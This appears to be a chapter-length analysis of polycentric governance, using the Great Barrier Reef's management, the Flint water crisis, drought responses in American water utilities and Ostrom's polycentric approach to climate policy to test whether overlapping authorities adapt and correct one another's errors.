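The federal government created the park in 1975, when Australians were worried about oil drilling, mining and unexplained outbreaks of crown-of-thorns starfish, which eat coral. The federal Great Barrier Reef Marine Park Authority divides the park into zones and decides what people may do in each. Queensland governs the neighbouring land and some waters close to shore, where it runs its own marine park under similar rules. In 1979 the two governments formally agreed to manage the reef together, and a forum of their ministers has made the main joint decisions.

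UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural and scientific agency, has overseen the reef since it became a World Heritage site in 1981. The World Heritage Committee, which consists of 21 national governments, makes the decisions about these sites. It can put a site on its "in danger" list, which embarrasses the host country but carries no fine. Local governments, industry associations, conservation groups, scientists and Traditional Owners (the region's Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander peoples) also take part in governing the reef, though many cannot make binding rules.

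The park authority is less independent than its name suggests, because the federal environment minister can limit its decisions. *Building blocks of polycentric governance* (Morrison, Bodin and colleagues, 2023) therefore treats it as a participant in the system, not a final decision-maker. The clearest examples of formally independent centres are the federal government, Queensland and the World Heritage Committee.

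These bodies face four main threats, and their powers are much better suited to some than to others. The figures on fish and sediment come from *Navigating the transition to ecosystem-based management of the Great Barrier Reef, Australia* (Olsson, Folke and Hughes, 2008).

| Threat | Effect on the reef | Who can control it |
|---|---|---|
| Fishing | Heavily fished inshore reefs had as little as a sixth of the coral trout, by weight, found in nearby closed areas | The park authority through zoning, and Queensland through fishing rules |
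| Farm run-off | Sediment from the land increased five- to tenfold after about 1870, and extra nutrients may help starfish multiply | Mainly Queensland, with federal laws and money |
| Ports and coastal building | Construction and shipping put pressure on habitats near the shore | Queensland, local governments and the federal environment department |
| Warming seas | Overheated corals expel the algae that feed them, which turns them white and can kill them | All the countries that emit greenhouse gases |

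### How the park closed a third of its area to fishing

By the late 1980s, the park authority had closed about 5% of the park to fishing, mostly coral reefs in the remote far north. A new zoning plan raised this to 33% in 2004. Olsson and colleagues used documents and interviews with 22 people involved to trace how the authority achieved this.

The authority began the work in 1998, after unusually warm water had bleached large parts of the reef. Scientists had also realised that the closed areas left out many habitats the reef depends on. They combined about 40 datasets to divide the park into 70 natural regions, only 30 of which were reefs. The final plan closed at least 20% of each region.

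Winning support was difficult because some recreational fishers strongly opposed the closures and many people still thought of the reef as untouched. The authority ran an advertising campaign about the damage and polled the public, then used the results to persuade politicians. It held several hundred small information sessions rather than organising large meetings, which a few angry people could dominate. The public sent 10,190 written submissions before the draft plan and another 21,500 in response to it. The authority handled all this without extra funding by moving staff from other work.

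Timing also mattered, because the plan had to spend 15 sitting days before the federal Parliament and an election was due in 2004. The authority's chair, Virginia Chadwick, and the environment minister, David Kemp, submitted it in December 2003 so that it could take effect in July 2004, before the election. The government also agreed to compensate commercial fishers and others for their losses.

This was a clear change of rules in response to new knowledge, which is part of what adaptation requires. Olsson and colleagues focused on how the change happened, and it was too early to judge its full ecological effect. The greater weight of coral trout in older closed areas was a good reason to expect some benefit, at least for fish.

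The rezoning also depended heavily on central authority. One federal agency covered the whole park, and one parliament could approve the plan. Queensland, scientists, tourism lobbyists and thousands of residents influenced the result, but the plan did not need their unanimous consent. Its success supports the prediction that a body adapts well when its boundaries contain the problem, as the park's boundaries contained the fishing. Most of the sediment came from farms outside the park.

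### How protection weakened behind a stable structure

The rezoning won 19 awards, yet by 2014 UNESCO was considering listing the reef as "in danger". In *Evolving polycentric governance of the Great Barrier Reef* (2017), the political geographer Tiffany Morrison set out to explain the decline. She used 231 official documents from 1975 to 2016, 32 interviews, observations of seven government and scientific meetings, and data on population, jobs and the economy.

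Morrison examined the structure, context and effectiveness of the reef's governance over time. Structure meant the bodies involved and the connections among them, and context included a nearby mining boom. She found that a robust polycentric structure had developed by 2011, but she also identified at least ten types of change from 2005 onward, several of which undermined it.

She grouped these changes into three processes. In drift, conditions change and the system fails to keep up. In conversion, people deliberately redirect it toward different goals. In realignment, it adjusts again after a shock or outside pressure, as it did after UNESCO intervened and the corals bleached in 2016. The structure could remain dense and stable throughout, which made the loss of effectiveness harder to notice.

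The process began with drift, as Queensland's mining industry and population grew quickly and increased the demands on every agency responsible for the reef. Morrison (2017) says in *The Great Barrier Reef's safety net is becoming more complex*, an article for general readers, that core funding failed to keep pace with costs. The park authority's own resources stopped growing between 2005 and 2015.

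The authority also lost independence in small steps. In the mid-2000s, a wider restructuring of federal agencies gave the minister more control. A later Australian Government review describes one model behind that restructuring, in which a minister governs an agency's executives directly, with support from the department. None of these steps abolished the authority, so a diagram of the system would still include it.

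A policy introduced in 2012 required developers to compensate for damage by paying into the Reef Trust, a fund for improving water quality. Morrison found that this made it easier to get consent for development. The policy also created a conflict of interest, because the federal environment department both approved projects and oversaw the fund. She found no evidence of corruption, but also no safeguard against undue industry influence. In a later summary, Morrison adds that national auditors criticised the department in 2016 for giving too little thought to other ways of running the scheme.

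The most visible losses came in 2013, when Queensland repealed laws protecting coasts and river catchments, and in 2014, when the federal government repealed climate laws and policies. Meanwhile, governments kept announcing new plans, funds and programmes, so anyone counting them would have thought that protection was growing. Morrison reports that people working on the reef had to spend more time on how all the parts fitted together and less on making them work.

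Both governments retreated within about a year, although having two should have provided some insurance. Morrison lists pressure from the resource industry and a local backlash against conservation among the stresses on the system. If these stresses influenced both governments, the two retreats had shared causes.

Morrison describes losses mostly in laws, staffing and independence, which are better evidence of declining capacity than of how much coral died as a result. These losses also do not show that a centralised system would have done better, since a single government under the same pressure could have repealed all the protections at once. Morrison says that polycentric systems can be stable and effective, and she objects to complexity that conceals a decline.

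### New venues and missing links

In a 2023 study, Morrison, Bodin and colleagues modelled the system in 1980, the early 2000s and 2015 to see how the connections within it changed. Each model linked types of participant, such as state government or industry associations, to eight issues and to the venues where governments made decisions. The original venue was the forum of federal and Queensland ministers. The 2015 model included the World Heritage Committee as a second venue.

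The researchers then searched for 17 small patterns of links. In one, two participants work together and belong to the same venue. In another, two participants have no link, even though they belong to separate venues that deal with connected issues. The researchers compared how often each pattern occurred with how often it occurred in 10,000 random networks with the same number of links. A pattern that occurs far more often than it would by chance probably reflects how people chose to work.

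Both patterns were unusually common in 2015. Participants within a venue coordinated well, but venues coordinated poorly with each other. For example, the World Heritage Committee dealt with coastal development, which affects plants and animals along the shore, but in the model only the ministers' forum dealt with biodiversity. Morrison and colleagues concluded that new venues had improved participation and specialised work, but that the system as a whole had become less able to resolve conflicts and adapt to new problems.

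That conclusion goes somewhat further than the data. The researchers used the pattern of links to infer a weaker ability to resolve conflict, and did not count how many disputes the parties settled. A missing link might mean that two organisations were in a bitter stalemate or that they had little reason to talk. The model also had only two venues, so much of the result depends on the arrival of one committee. Some participants still worked across both venues, which left a way to reconnect them.

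The World Heritage Committee made coordination harder, but it also brought outside scrutiny while both Australian governments were weakening their laws. A simpler system without the committee might have had fewer conflicts only because nobody was in a position to object.

### Three kinds of power

Advocates often present polycentric governance as a way to check central power. Morrison, Adger and colleagues objected in *Mitigation and adaptation in polycentric systems* (2017) that this had led researchers to overlook how much power still mattered within such systems. *The black box of power in polycentric environmental governance* (Morrison, Adger and colleagues, 2019) develops the criticism, defines power as participants' uneven ability to influence goals, processes and results, and distinguishes three types.

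| Type of power | How people use it | Example from the reef |
|---|---|---|
| Power by design | They make laws, levy taxes or hold formal authority | The federal government requires conservation and sustainable use of the reef, in agreement with Queensland |
| Pragmatic power | They decide how, or whether, to apply the rules in daily work | Officials sympathetic to industry use their discretion to avoid applying rules against new threats |
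| Framing power | They influence how others see an issue and what gets onto the agenda | Industry groups, politicians and parts of the media portray reef regulation as an obstacle to growth, which builds support for repealing laws |

Only power by design appears in statutes and organisational charts. Researchers need interviews and long observation to detect pragmatic power, and they can study framing power by analysing public arguments and tracing their effects. Morrison and colleagues argue that polycentric systems, because they are complex, hide unequal power more effectively than other types of governance do. Two systems might look equally dispersed on paper even if a few participants dominate one of them.

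Power can also help the reef. Before the rezoning, the park authority used framing power of its own by advertising the damage to the reef. Without this advertising, it probably could not have closed so much of the park to fishing.

Central governments can also be vulnerable to industry influence, perhaps more so when an industry has only one ministry to win over. Morrison and colleagues accept that power is uneven under every form of governance. They do not measure whether outsiders take longer to discover abuses in polycentric systems, so their claim about concealment is plausible but untested.

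The reef's history gives mixed support to that claim. Slow cuts to independence and funding were easy to miss in a crowded system, but the repeals of 2013 and 2014 were public. The conflict of interest over the Reef Trust arose because one department held two roles, so giving one role to a separate body would have been a more polycentric solution. Complexity may have made these problems harder to see as a whole, but it did not create all of them.

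### What reef authorities cannot control

Morrison calls coral bleaching a "governance disaster" as well as an ecological crisis. The two should be considered separately, because no reef authority could have kept the water cool in 2016. Closing an area to fishing does not protect it from a marine heatwave. The Australian Marine Conservation Society (2020), a campaign group, similarly wrote that the critical causes of decline all began outside the World Heritage area.

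Australia can cut its own emissions and press other countries to do the same, so Morrison has good reason to count the 2014 repeal of climate policy as a failure. But Australia produces only a small share of the world's emissions, and the repeal by itself can explain very little of the warming that bleached the reef.

Local bodies have more influence over how well corals recover between heatwaves than over the heatwaves themselves. For example, they can reduce the sediment that smothers coral and seagrass. Total coral cover is therefore a poor test of reef governance, since it can fall while local management improves. A fairer test is whether governments meet their pollution targets, limit tree clearing and enforce fishing rules, and their record on these is mixed.

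### UNESCO's pressure up to 2026

For more than a decade, UNESCO has threatened to list the reef as "in danger" without doing so. In 2015 it held back after Australia produced a long-term strategy, the Reef 2050 Plan, which barely addressed climate change. The next year the Australian government successfully lobbied UNESCO to remove the reef from a report on climate change and World Heritage sites.

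In 2021 a UNESCO draft decision recommended listing the reef as "in danger". Scoop's *Great Barrier Reef In Danger, UN World Heritage Committee Draft Report Finds* quoted the Australian environment minister's complaint that UNESCO had relied on a desk review and consulted too little. The World Heritage Committee did not list the reef in 2021 or 2024. After the 2024 decision, the park authority, now called the Reef Authority, said the committee had praised Australia's efforts but remained concerned about climate change and local threats.

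In 2025 the committee asked for a full report on the reef's condition by February 2026. Day and Heron, in *UNESCO expresses ‘utmost concern’ at the state of the Great Barrier Reef*, noted that water pollution and unsustainable fishing remained problems despite large government investments. When Australia submitted its report, the Australian Marine Conservation Society and WWF-Australia (2026) gave UNESCO their own critique of it, so UNESCO had a source of information besides the government it was assessing.

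By then the reef had suffered its sixth mass bleaching since 2016, and hard coral cover had fallen substantially in 2024-2025, according to the South China Morning Post's *Australia’s Great Barrier Reef avoids ‘in danger’ listing by Unesco* (2026). In its draft decision in July 2026, UNESCO said the reef was still resilient but its ability to withstand and recover from such events was increasingly compromised. The Reef Authority described the reef's outstanding universal value, the quality that earned its World Heritage status, as "whole and intact".

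The committee again decided against an "in danger" listing later that month. According to the Reef Authority, it recognised closer cooperation between the federal and Queensland governments and the value of the starfish control programme. The Australian Marine Conservation Society's *World Heritage Committee keeps Great Barrier Reef in its sights* (2026) stressed that the committee had also singled out water pollution and urged Australia to finally meet its targets.

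This long series of warnings only weakly supports the idea that overlapping overseers correct one another's errors. UNESCO noticed the decline and kept attention on it, but it depends on governments to act. Reuters' *Australia welcomes draft UNESCO decision to keep Great Barrier Reef off* (2026) reported that Australia had lobbied for years against a listing that UN scientists had recommended. The threat of listing may still have encouraged reforms, although domestic campaigns and repeated bleaching also added pressure for them.

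Several reforms experts proposed after the 2016 bleaching would repair the polycentric system without centralising it. At a workshop that Morrison describes, officials, scientists and industry representatives recommended restoring the formal council of ministers, making the park authority more independent and funding protection properly. Their top priority was meeting Australia's climate commitments.

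More recent reforms target specific threats. In *UNESCO says Australia must do more to protect the Reef* (2026), WWF-Australia welcomed changes to national environmental law in 2025 that addressed tree clearing, but said their value would depend on how governments applied them. UNESCO also wants commercial gill nets out of the reef's waters by mid-2027 and more ambitious cuts in emissions. Australia must report on water quality by December 2028 and on the reef's overall condition a year later. WWF-Australia warned that a strong El Niño in the summer of 2026-27 could cause another mass bleaching well before either report is due.

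## The Flint water crisis

When the drinking water in Flint, Michigan, became unsafe in 2014, several overseers had the legal power to intervene, unlike UNESCO, which can embarrass a government over a damaged reef but cannot give it orders. Yet the city kept using the same water source for almost 18 months. Flint is therefore a hard test of the claim that overlapping authorities catch one another's errors.

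Flint, a city of nearly 100,000 people, had bought treated water from Detroit since 1967. By 2014 it was in financial trouble, and Michigan's governor, Rick Snyder, had put it under an emergency manager, a state appointee who takes over the powers of the mayor and council. To save money, the city left Detroit's system on April 25, 2014, and began treating water from the Flint River, which it planned to use until a new regional supplier was ready in 2016. The switch was a maladaptation because it was a response to the city's financial trouble that left residents worse off.

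Most of the record comes from two official investigations, both of which criticised the governments behind them. *Flint Water Advisory Task Force Final Report* (Davis, Kolb and colleagues, 2016), written for a task force that Snyder had appointed, puts most of the blame on the state. *Management Weaknesses Delayed Response to Flint Water Crisis* (2018), by the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) own Office of Inspector General, faults the EPA.

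### What went wrong in the pipes

Detroit's water contained an additive that coats the inside of pipes and limits corrosion. The river water was highly corrosive, and Flint's plant added nothing equivalent. Water that left the plant almost free of lead could therefore pick it up from old service lines, which connect homes to the water main, and from household plumbing. *Learning from the Flint Water Crisis* (Jacobson, Boufides and colleagues, 2018) puts the cost of corrosion control at about $140 a day, or roughly $75,000 for the whole time Flint used the river. By September 2017, the federal and state governments had spent more than $400 million on the response.

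The plant was not ready. Early estimates for upgrading it exceeded $60 million, but the state regulator, the Michigan Department of Environmental Quality, approved about $8 million of work, apparently because the city could not afford more. Eight days before the switch, the plant's water quality manager warned the regulator that if water went out within the next couple of weeks, "it will be against my direction".

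Under the federal Lead and Copper Rule, a large water system that changes its source must keep its corrosion control. The state regulator misread the rule and told Flint to test the water for two six-month periods before deciding whether it needed treatment. Even on that reading, Flint should have started treatment if the 90th-percentile lead level in sampled homes exceeded 5 parts per billion (ppb). The level was 6 ppb in the first round, which ended in December 2014, but the regulator ordered the second round anyway. The second round gave a level of 11 ppb in July 2015, and the regulator did not tell Flint to arrange treatment until August. A review found that the regulator had never asked the EPA how the rule applied to Flint (Michigan Public, 2015).

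Lead levels in Flint's water were probably higher than the tests showed. The city had no accurate list of homes with lead service lines, so it could not concentrate its tests on them as the rule required. It also told residents to run their taps before taking a sample, which flushed away some of the water standing in lead pipes. Officials were reassured by results below 15 ppb, the level at which a city must warn the public and start replacing lead lines.

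### Who could have acted

There were many other warnings. The city found *E. coli* in the water in August 2014 and told residents to boil it. In October, General Motors stopped using the water because it was corroding parts, according to the Michigan Civil Rights Commission's *MCRC Executive Summary*. The next day, senior staff in the governor's office urged a return to Detroit's supply. In January 2015, the state gave bottled water to its own employees in Flint.

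| Body | What it could do | What it knew | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| City water department | Treat and test the water | The plant was unprepared in April 2014 | Warned the state regulator, then opened the plant under pressure from above |
| Emergency manager | Choose the city's water supplier | Residents were complaining, and the water had broken bacteria limits | Turned down Detroit's January 2015 offer to reconnect the city and waive a $4 million fee |
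| State regulator | Refuse a permit or require corrosion control | The plant's staff had objected, and lead exceeded 5 ppb | Asked for more tests and told the EPA that treatment was in place |
| Governor | Replace the emergency manager and agency heads | Senior staff wanted to return to Detroit's water | Relied on the regulator's assurances until October 2015 |
| County health department | Investigate disease and issue public health orders | Legionnaires' disease might be linked to the water, from October 2014 | Consulted outside experts but did not use its full powers |
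| EPA regional office | Order treatment, declare an emergency or attach conditions to grants | Flint had no corrosion control, from April 2015 | Gave advice, asked for information and negotiated with the state |

The EPA also had the power to take back enforcement from Michigan altogether. The city council could do nothing, because the emergency manager held the council's authority.

### How the error came to light

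In February 2015, a test found 104 ppb of lead in one resident's tap water. She called the EPA and explained that the city and state had blamed her plumbing, although her pipes were plastic. A second test in March found 397 ppb.

A scientist in the EPA's regional office asked the state what corrosion control Flint was using. The state regulator replied that the city had an "optimized" programme, then admitted in April that the city had none. The scientist told the regulator that treatment should have continued after the switch, and that flushing taps was probably hiding much higher lead levels. EPA staff took pieces of the resident's service line and sent them to Virginia Tech for analysis. In June the scientist wrote an interim report on the danger, and the report reached a resident and then the public. A senior regional official nevertheless told the head of the office that an agreement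 with the state was close, and the EPA issued no order.

Marc Edwards, an engineering professor at Virginia Tech, told the city in August that his team had begun its own lead tests. The team found 110 homes above 5 ppb, 43 above 15 ppb and one above 1,000 ppb. It described 40% of homes as having elevated lead. If that meant above 5 ppb, the team had sampled about 275 homes, and roughly 16% were above 15 ppb. These homes were not the official sample, for which the federal rule required action if 10% were above 15 ppb.

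Mona Hanna-Attisha, a paediatrician at Flint's Hurley hospital, then looked at children's blood tests and released the results on September 24. The state's chief medical officer confirmed them a week later. Flint returned to Detroit's water on October 16, less than eight weeks after Edwards announced the tests. The pipes were so damaged that lead did not fall below the federal action level until late 2016.

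### How much harm the water did

Hanna-Attisha found that the number of children whose blood lead exceeded the threshold for elevated levels rose 90% after the switch. The percentage would be the same if cases had risen from 10 to 19 or from 100 to 190, and it does not measure the average increase in children's blood lead. The state's confirmation makes it more certain that cases rose, but it does not establish how many children were injured.

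Bangor Daily News' *Scathing Flint crisis report blames state officials* (2016) gives the task force's estimate that the switch potentially exposed more than 95,000 residents, including about 9,000 children under six. The amount of lead each person swallowed depended on their pipes and how much tap water they drank.

At least 12 people died of Legionnaires' disease, a severe form of pneumonia, in the Flint outbreaks of 2014 and 2015. Jacobson and colleagues call the switch to river water the leading suspected cause but note that the source is disputed. Counting these deaths with the harm from lead would combine two hazards with different causes and degrees of certainty.

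### Deference among the overseers

One explanation for the long delay is that each overseer left the problem to another. The EPA's regional office received 87 complaints about Flint's water before the federal emergency order, 30 of them mentioning lead. It typically answered with form letters referring people back to the city or the state regulator. The EPA Office of Inspector General found no record of a reply to 11 of the complaints.

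The EPA had deferred to Michigan since long before 2014. It had let the state save money by no longer enforcing ten requirements of drinking water law, including penalties for reporting test results late. A contractor advised the state in 2010 to resume enforcing them, but by 2015 the number of unenforced requirements had grown to 11. The EPA's regional office valued its partnership with the state, and neither side had settled when the EPA would step in.

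When the two agencies disagreed about corrosion control in July 2015, the state asked for a legal opinion. The regional office did not formally request one from headquarters until September 30. Headquarters replied with a general memo on November 3, after Flint had switched back to Detroit's water. The county health department had similar trouble investigating Legionnaires' disease. The city and the state regulator did not cooperate, and federal health officials did not help because the state had not asked them to.

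Government Executive's *IG Faults EPA for Not Intervening Seven Months Sooner in Flint Water* (2016) quotes the EPA's defence that it acted as soon as the city's and state's failure "became apparent". The state's false assurance excuses some of the delay, but only until April 2015. The EPA issued its emergency order in January 2016, three months after Flint returned to Detroit's water. Mother Jones' *Task Force* (2016) quotes the task force, which doubted the agency's willingness to enforce the law "in the absence of widespread public outrage".

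The overseers also relied on the same information. The city sent its flawed test results to the state regulator, which then gave assurances to both the governor and the EPA, so the overseers' failures were partly correlated. The residents, Edwards and Hanna-Attisha had independent data but no power to change the water supply, and the EPA scientist who also had data could not issue an order. The agencies that could change the supply mostly lacked data of their own.

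Jacobson and colleagues argue that many of the failures could have been avoided with fewer agencies involved, but that depends on which agencies remained. If the state regulator had been the only one, nobody else in government would have had the authority to question its reading of the rule. Jacobson and colleagues also found that, although the agencies' responsibilities overlapped, Michigan law gave public health agencies no defined role in regulating large water systems.

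To make overlapping state and federal oversight work better, the inspector general's office recommended that the EPA set a clear policy on when it will intervene if a state does not act, and create a system to track complaints and assess the risks they reveal. The EPA agreed to both. Such a policy would make it harder for EPA officials to excuse deferring to a state, but they would still have to be willing to confront a state they work with every day.

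### Outsiders and the emergency manager

A more favourable reading is that a system with many independent participants eventually corrected itself. Davis and colleagues credit residents, experts inside and outside government, and journalists with exposing the crisis. Detroit's utility also gave Flint an alternative supply, much as recycled water did for the Los Angeles basins when cheap imports ended. Without a second supplier, Flint would have had to repair its treatment while people kept drinking the river water.

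But a hospital doctor and a university laboratory are not decision centres, since they cannot make or enforce rules about water. A centralised state with independent universities and press might have discovered the lead in the same way. The correction is therefore better evidence for the value of independent information than for that of overlapping authority. It also came too late to protect people who had been drinking the water since 2014.

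The emergency manager's role suggests instead that the case counts against centralisation. Davis and colleagues concluded that emergency managers had removed the checks that come with elected local government. The city, the state regulator and the state health department were formally separate, but the governor appointed the emergency manager and the heads of both departments, as Bridge Michigan's *Flint report offers damning verdict state emergency manager law* points out. Flint therefore had fewer independent centres of decision-making than the number of separate bodies suggests.

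This reading best explains why the city chose the river and refused to stop using it, since elected officials would have had more reason to listen to angry voters. It explains the lack of corrosion control less well, because the regulator could have given an elected council the same bad advice, and the county and the EPA kept their powers throughout. Concentrated state power did much to create the crisis, but bodies outside the state's control helped prolong it by deferring to the state.

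### New York and Flint under the same federal structure

In *Breaking bad*, Biddle and Baehler (2019) asked when polycentric governance leads to maladaptation. They compared Flint with New York City, whose water system had been an international model of collaborative governance for several decades. In both cities, federal, state and local bodies share authority over drinking water. Biddle and Baehler used process tracing, which reconstructs the steps from cause to result in each case, to find out why similar structures led to such different decisions.

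Biddle and Baehler concluded that a polycentric system can keep its formal structure but stop functioning when several problems converge across its levels. These include habitually lax enforcement, incentives to avoid blame instead of solving problems, lasting imbalances of power and large inequalities of wealth. They also blame a lack of leadership and of social capital, meaning the trust and connections that help people act together. Political leaders matter in their explanation because they influence whether the bodies in a system use their powers and whose complaints those bodies take seriously.

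The Michigan Civil Rights Commission doubted that the Flint crisis would have been allowed to happen in Ann Arbor or Birmingham, two other Michigan cities. It argued that decades of segregation had left Flint's residents, most of them people of color, without the political influence to make officials listen. The commission also admitted that it had failed to answer residents' early calls for help.

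Comparing New York's celebrated system with Flint's notorious one provides good evidence that structure alone does not guarantee adaptation. The comparison is less useful for ranking the causes, because Flint had so many disadvantages at once. The two cities also shared a federal framework, but Flint's emergency manager made their structures less alike.

### Drought in sixteen American cities

In *Design for Dynamic Fitness*, Garcia, Deslatte and colleagues (2026) compared 16 large American water utilities from 1990 to 2024, including Detroit's but not Flint's, to study how institutions affect the speed and quality of a utility's response. "Dynamic fitness" is their term for the ability to anticipate problems and respond as conditions change. They sorted the institutions around each utility into archetypes, or recurring patterns, and examined how the cities dealt with droughts.

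| Archetype | Main features | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Centralised | Decisions come from the top, with little local flexibility | None in the sample |
| Constrained | The state oversees water rates, and local managers have limited discretion | In San Jose, the state responded to the 2007-09 drought but the city did not |
| Enabled | The state requires planning but leaves utilities more choice | Charlotte responded promptly in 2008 and 2012, after the state had invested in drought information |
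| Decentralised | The state neither oversees rates nor requires drought planning | Harrisburg built a backup pumping station after the 1991-92 drought, but later had less money for such work |

Garcia and colleagues concluded that utilities in difficult conditions need to be able to both interpret information and choose among varied responses. Investing in one ability without the other brings diminishing returns. Both are expensive, but regional polycentric arrangements can reduce the cost by letting utilities share information and experience. Giving utilities more flexibility can also reduce state control, which may be a disadvantage during a statewide drought.

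A city's archetype did not reliably predict its response. San Antonio had the same type of institutions as San Jose and a similarly dry climate, but it responded promptly and effectively to a drought in 2011. Garcia and colleagues suggest that a planning process for the whole aquifer, which San Antonio's utility had to join, may explain the difference. This is consistent with the history of the Los Angeles basins, though one city is not enough evidence to establish the cause.

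Like the studies of Kenya's reform, this one has no capable central authority for comparison. Droughts are also easier to recognise than contaminated water, because everyone can see a reservoir falling, whereas officials in Flint could argue for months about whether the city had a lead problem.

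## Climate policy by nations, states and cities

Carbon dioxide warms the whole planet wherever it is emitted, so every country gains from other countries' emissions cuts even if it makes none itself. Elinor Ostrom brought the idea of polycentric governance into climate policy by disputing the conclusion of many analysts that only a global agreement could solve this problem.

### Ostrom's case for acting before a treaty

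Ostrom (2009) argued in *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change*, a background paper for the World Bank, that governments should not wait for a global solution. More than 180 countries had ratified the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, but the United States had not, and countries still disagreed about how much to cut emissions and who should pay. *Advantages of a Polycentric Approach to Climate Change Policy* (Cole, 2015) credits Ostrom with leading a wider search for workable policies below the global level.

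She argued in part that cutting emissions often brings local benefits. Insulation lowers a family's heating bill, and less traffic means cleaner air. She cited a study of 51 American metropolitan areas that had reduced fine-particle pollution by a third since about 1980. The cleaner air accounted for roughly four months of extra life expectancy. A city can therefore have good reasons to cut emissions even if it ignores the global climate.

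These local benefits vary. *Enabling climate action* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 types of climate measure and found that solar farms and offshore wind mostly improved health by reducing air pollution, but had mixed effects on wildlife. Solar farms can also compete with other uses of land, so people nearby may face the drawbacks while people elsewhere breathe cleaner air.

Ostrom also argued that cooperation depends on trust. Her research on shared forests and fisheries had found many groups that cooperated without an authority forcing them to, whereas the standard theory of collective action predicts that nobody will make a costly cut without one. These groups usually cooperated when members could talk to one another, had reliable information and knew that someone was checking. Such conditions are easier to create in a town than across the world. Even a compulsory policy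 needs some trust, since people who suspect others of cheating look for ways to cheat too.

Her third reason was that many governments could try different policies and compare the results. In 2008, Berkeley, California, began to pay the upfront cost of solar panels and insulation for property owners, who would repay it through their taxes over 20 years. Owners applied for all $1.5 million of the pilot money within ten minutes. Colorado copied the design that same year, passing a law that let its municipalities run similar schemes before Berkeley could know how much energy its scheme would save.

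A trial in Sacramento was more informative. The city's electricity utility picked 35,000 customers at random and sent them statements that compared their energy use with their neighbours'. After six months, these customers had cut their use by 2% more than those who received ordinary statements.

Mistakes in large schemes can also be large. Under the Kyoto Protocol, rich countries could buy credits from projects that reduced emissions in developing countries. Some manufacturers started producing HFC-23, a greenhouse gas, so they could sell credits for destroying it. Buyers paid more than €4.7 billion for these credits, although dealing with the gas directly would have cost about €100 million.

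Ostrom conceded that local and national action has four common drawbacks.

| Drawback | How it weakens climate action |
|---|---|
| Leakage | A factory moves to a place with weaker rules, or limits on logging in one forest raise timber prices and encourage logging in another |
| Inconsistent policies | A firm can sell a clean technology only where the rules suit it, and that market may be too small to justify the investment |
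| Free-riding | Some governments let their emissions rise while they benefit from cuts made elsewhere |
| Weak certification | Inspectors without the right skills or enough time approve projects that may cut very little |

Leakage is easy to miss because it happens outside the area that a government measures. If a carbon price cuts a region's emissions by 100 tonnes but 30 of those tonnes reappear abroad, the region will record a cut of 100 tonnes even though total emissions fell by only 70.

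Ostrom accepted that the world needed global policies as well, and that local cuts were still smaller than scientists thought necessary. She argued that the local cuts were better than doing nothing, and that other governments would learn from them what worked and how much it cost.

### How the Paris Agreement works

The 2015 Paris Agreement is closer to Ostrom's approach than Kyoto was. Each country writes its own pledge and submits a new one every five years, which is supposed to be more ambitious than the last. Governments report their progress under common rules and review every five years whether their combined efforts are enough to keep warming well below 2°C, and preferably to 1.5°C. They completed the first review in 2023, in time to inform the pledges due in 2025.

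In *Adaptation*, a chapter on polycentric climate governance, Biesbroek and Lesnikowski welcome the agreement as a move away from centralised control. The contrast with the earlier system can be exaggerated, because governments negotiated Kyoto's targets and the United States was free to stay out.

By the standards of polycentric theory, the Paris Agreement's weakest feature is its overarching rules. Countries must make pledges and report on them, but nobody can force a country to keep its pledge. In contrast, the water users around Los Angeles could take Hawthorne to court when it refused to limit its pumping. A country can also leave the agreement a year after giving notice, as the United States did in January 2026.

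Only countries and the European Union can be parties to the agreement, but other governments can adopt its goals. California and the Canadian province of Québec did so independently of their national governments.

### What research says about cutting emissions

Climate researchers use "adaptation" more narrowly than general governance researchers, to mean adjusting to the effects of climate change, such as floods and heatwaves. They call cutting emissions "mitigation". Governments could get better at both through trial and copying, but this needs to be tested separately for each. Adaptation is harder to measure, because the main benefit of a flood defence is avoided damage, whereas emissions cuts can be counted in tonnes. Free-riding should also be less of a problem for adaptation, because a town that builds a flood wall keeps most of the benefit.

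Kellner, Petrovics and Huitema's *Polycentric Climate Governance* (2024) is the broadest review of polycentric mitigation. They found 86 articles published since 2015 and analysed the 28 that had relevant evidence. Twelve were mainly about the role of the state, seven about how local action spreads, five about power and four about local democratic preferences. Most of the studies of single countries or smaller areas were in Europe.

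National governments mattered more than advocates of local action often assume. They set targets, funded programmes, coordinated lower levels of government and punished firms that broke the rules. Where the state did too little, companies could greenwash, or make themselves look greener than they were. Firms can regulate themselves to some extent, but one study found that this works only if the central government has a minimum level of capacity.

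Local action spread mainly through shared knowledge and international networks such as C40, whose members are large cities. C40 works closely with charitable foundations and favours technical and market-based solutions, which limits its members' freedom to design their own strategies. Cities that compete for investment and "green" jobs also have a reason to keep successful ideas to themselves. Both problems could reduce the benefits of having many cities try different things.

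The review found less evidence on democracy and power. In several places, citizens, scientists and local authorities worked out rules that suited local conditions. But people who support clean energy may still object to wind turbines near their homes, and residents may not want the policy that experts consider best. International climate initiatives are mostly headquartered in North America and Europe, so many formally separate bodies may share the same outlook.

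Kellner and colleagues considered reviewing how well polycentric climate governance performs but chose these four topics instead. Their findings help explain how the system works, but not how much it has reduced emissions.

### Pledges and actual cuts

Cities and companies have made many climate pledges, but these are weak evidence that they have cut emissions. Ostrom noted in 2009 that analysts who looked closely at local governments' reported achievements had questioned some of them. Even accurate figures can overstate the effect of a city's own policies. For example, if a city cuts its emissions by 30% as promised, but a cleaner national electricity grid would have cut them by 22% anyway, the city's policies achieved only the remaining 8 percentage points.

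Double counting is another problem. A company, its city and its state may all claim credit for the emissions cut by the same solar panels, so adding up their pledges would count that cut three times.

Emissions trading can completely cancel out a local cut in emissions. In the European Union's system, the authorities issue a limited number of permits, and power stations and factories need one for each tonne they emit. If a town persuades its power station to close early, another plant can buy the permits the station no longer needs. Total emissions stay the same unless the authorities withdraw the spare permits or lower the overall limit. The town's action helps only if it makes a lower limit politically easier.

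A good test of pledges would compare cities that made them with similar cities that did not, using data that start several years before the pledges. Researchers would also need to check whether polluting activities had moved elsewhere. The Sacramento trial had the advantage of a random comparison group, but it tested letters to households, and its effect was small.

### Whether anyone evaluates the experiments

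Vincent Ostrom and his co-authors expected independent governments to take account of one another if they had sufficient incentives. Jonas Schoenefeld's *Policy Evaluation in Polycentric Governance Systems* explains why this may not happen on its own. Officials are busy and often cautious, existing policies have powerful defenders, and governments tend to look for lessons elsewhere only when they are dissatisfied with their own policies. Learning from others may therefore require outside pressure, such as a duty to publish results. Polycentric theory has no obvious place for an authority that could impose such a duty on all the centres.

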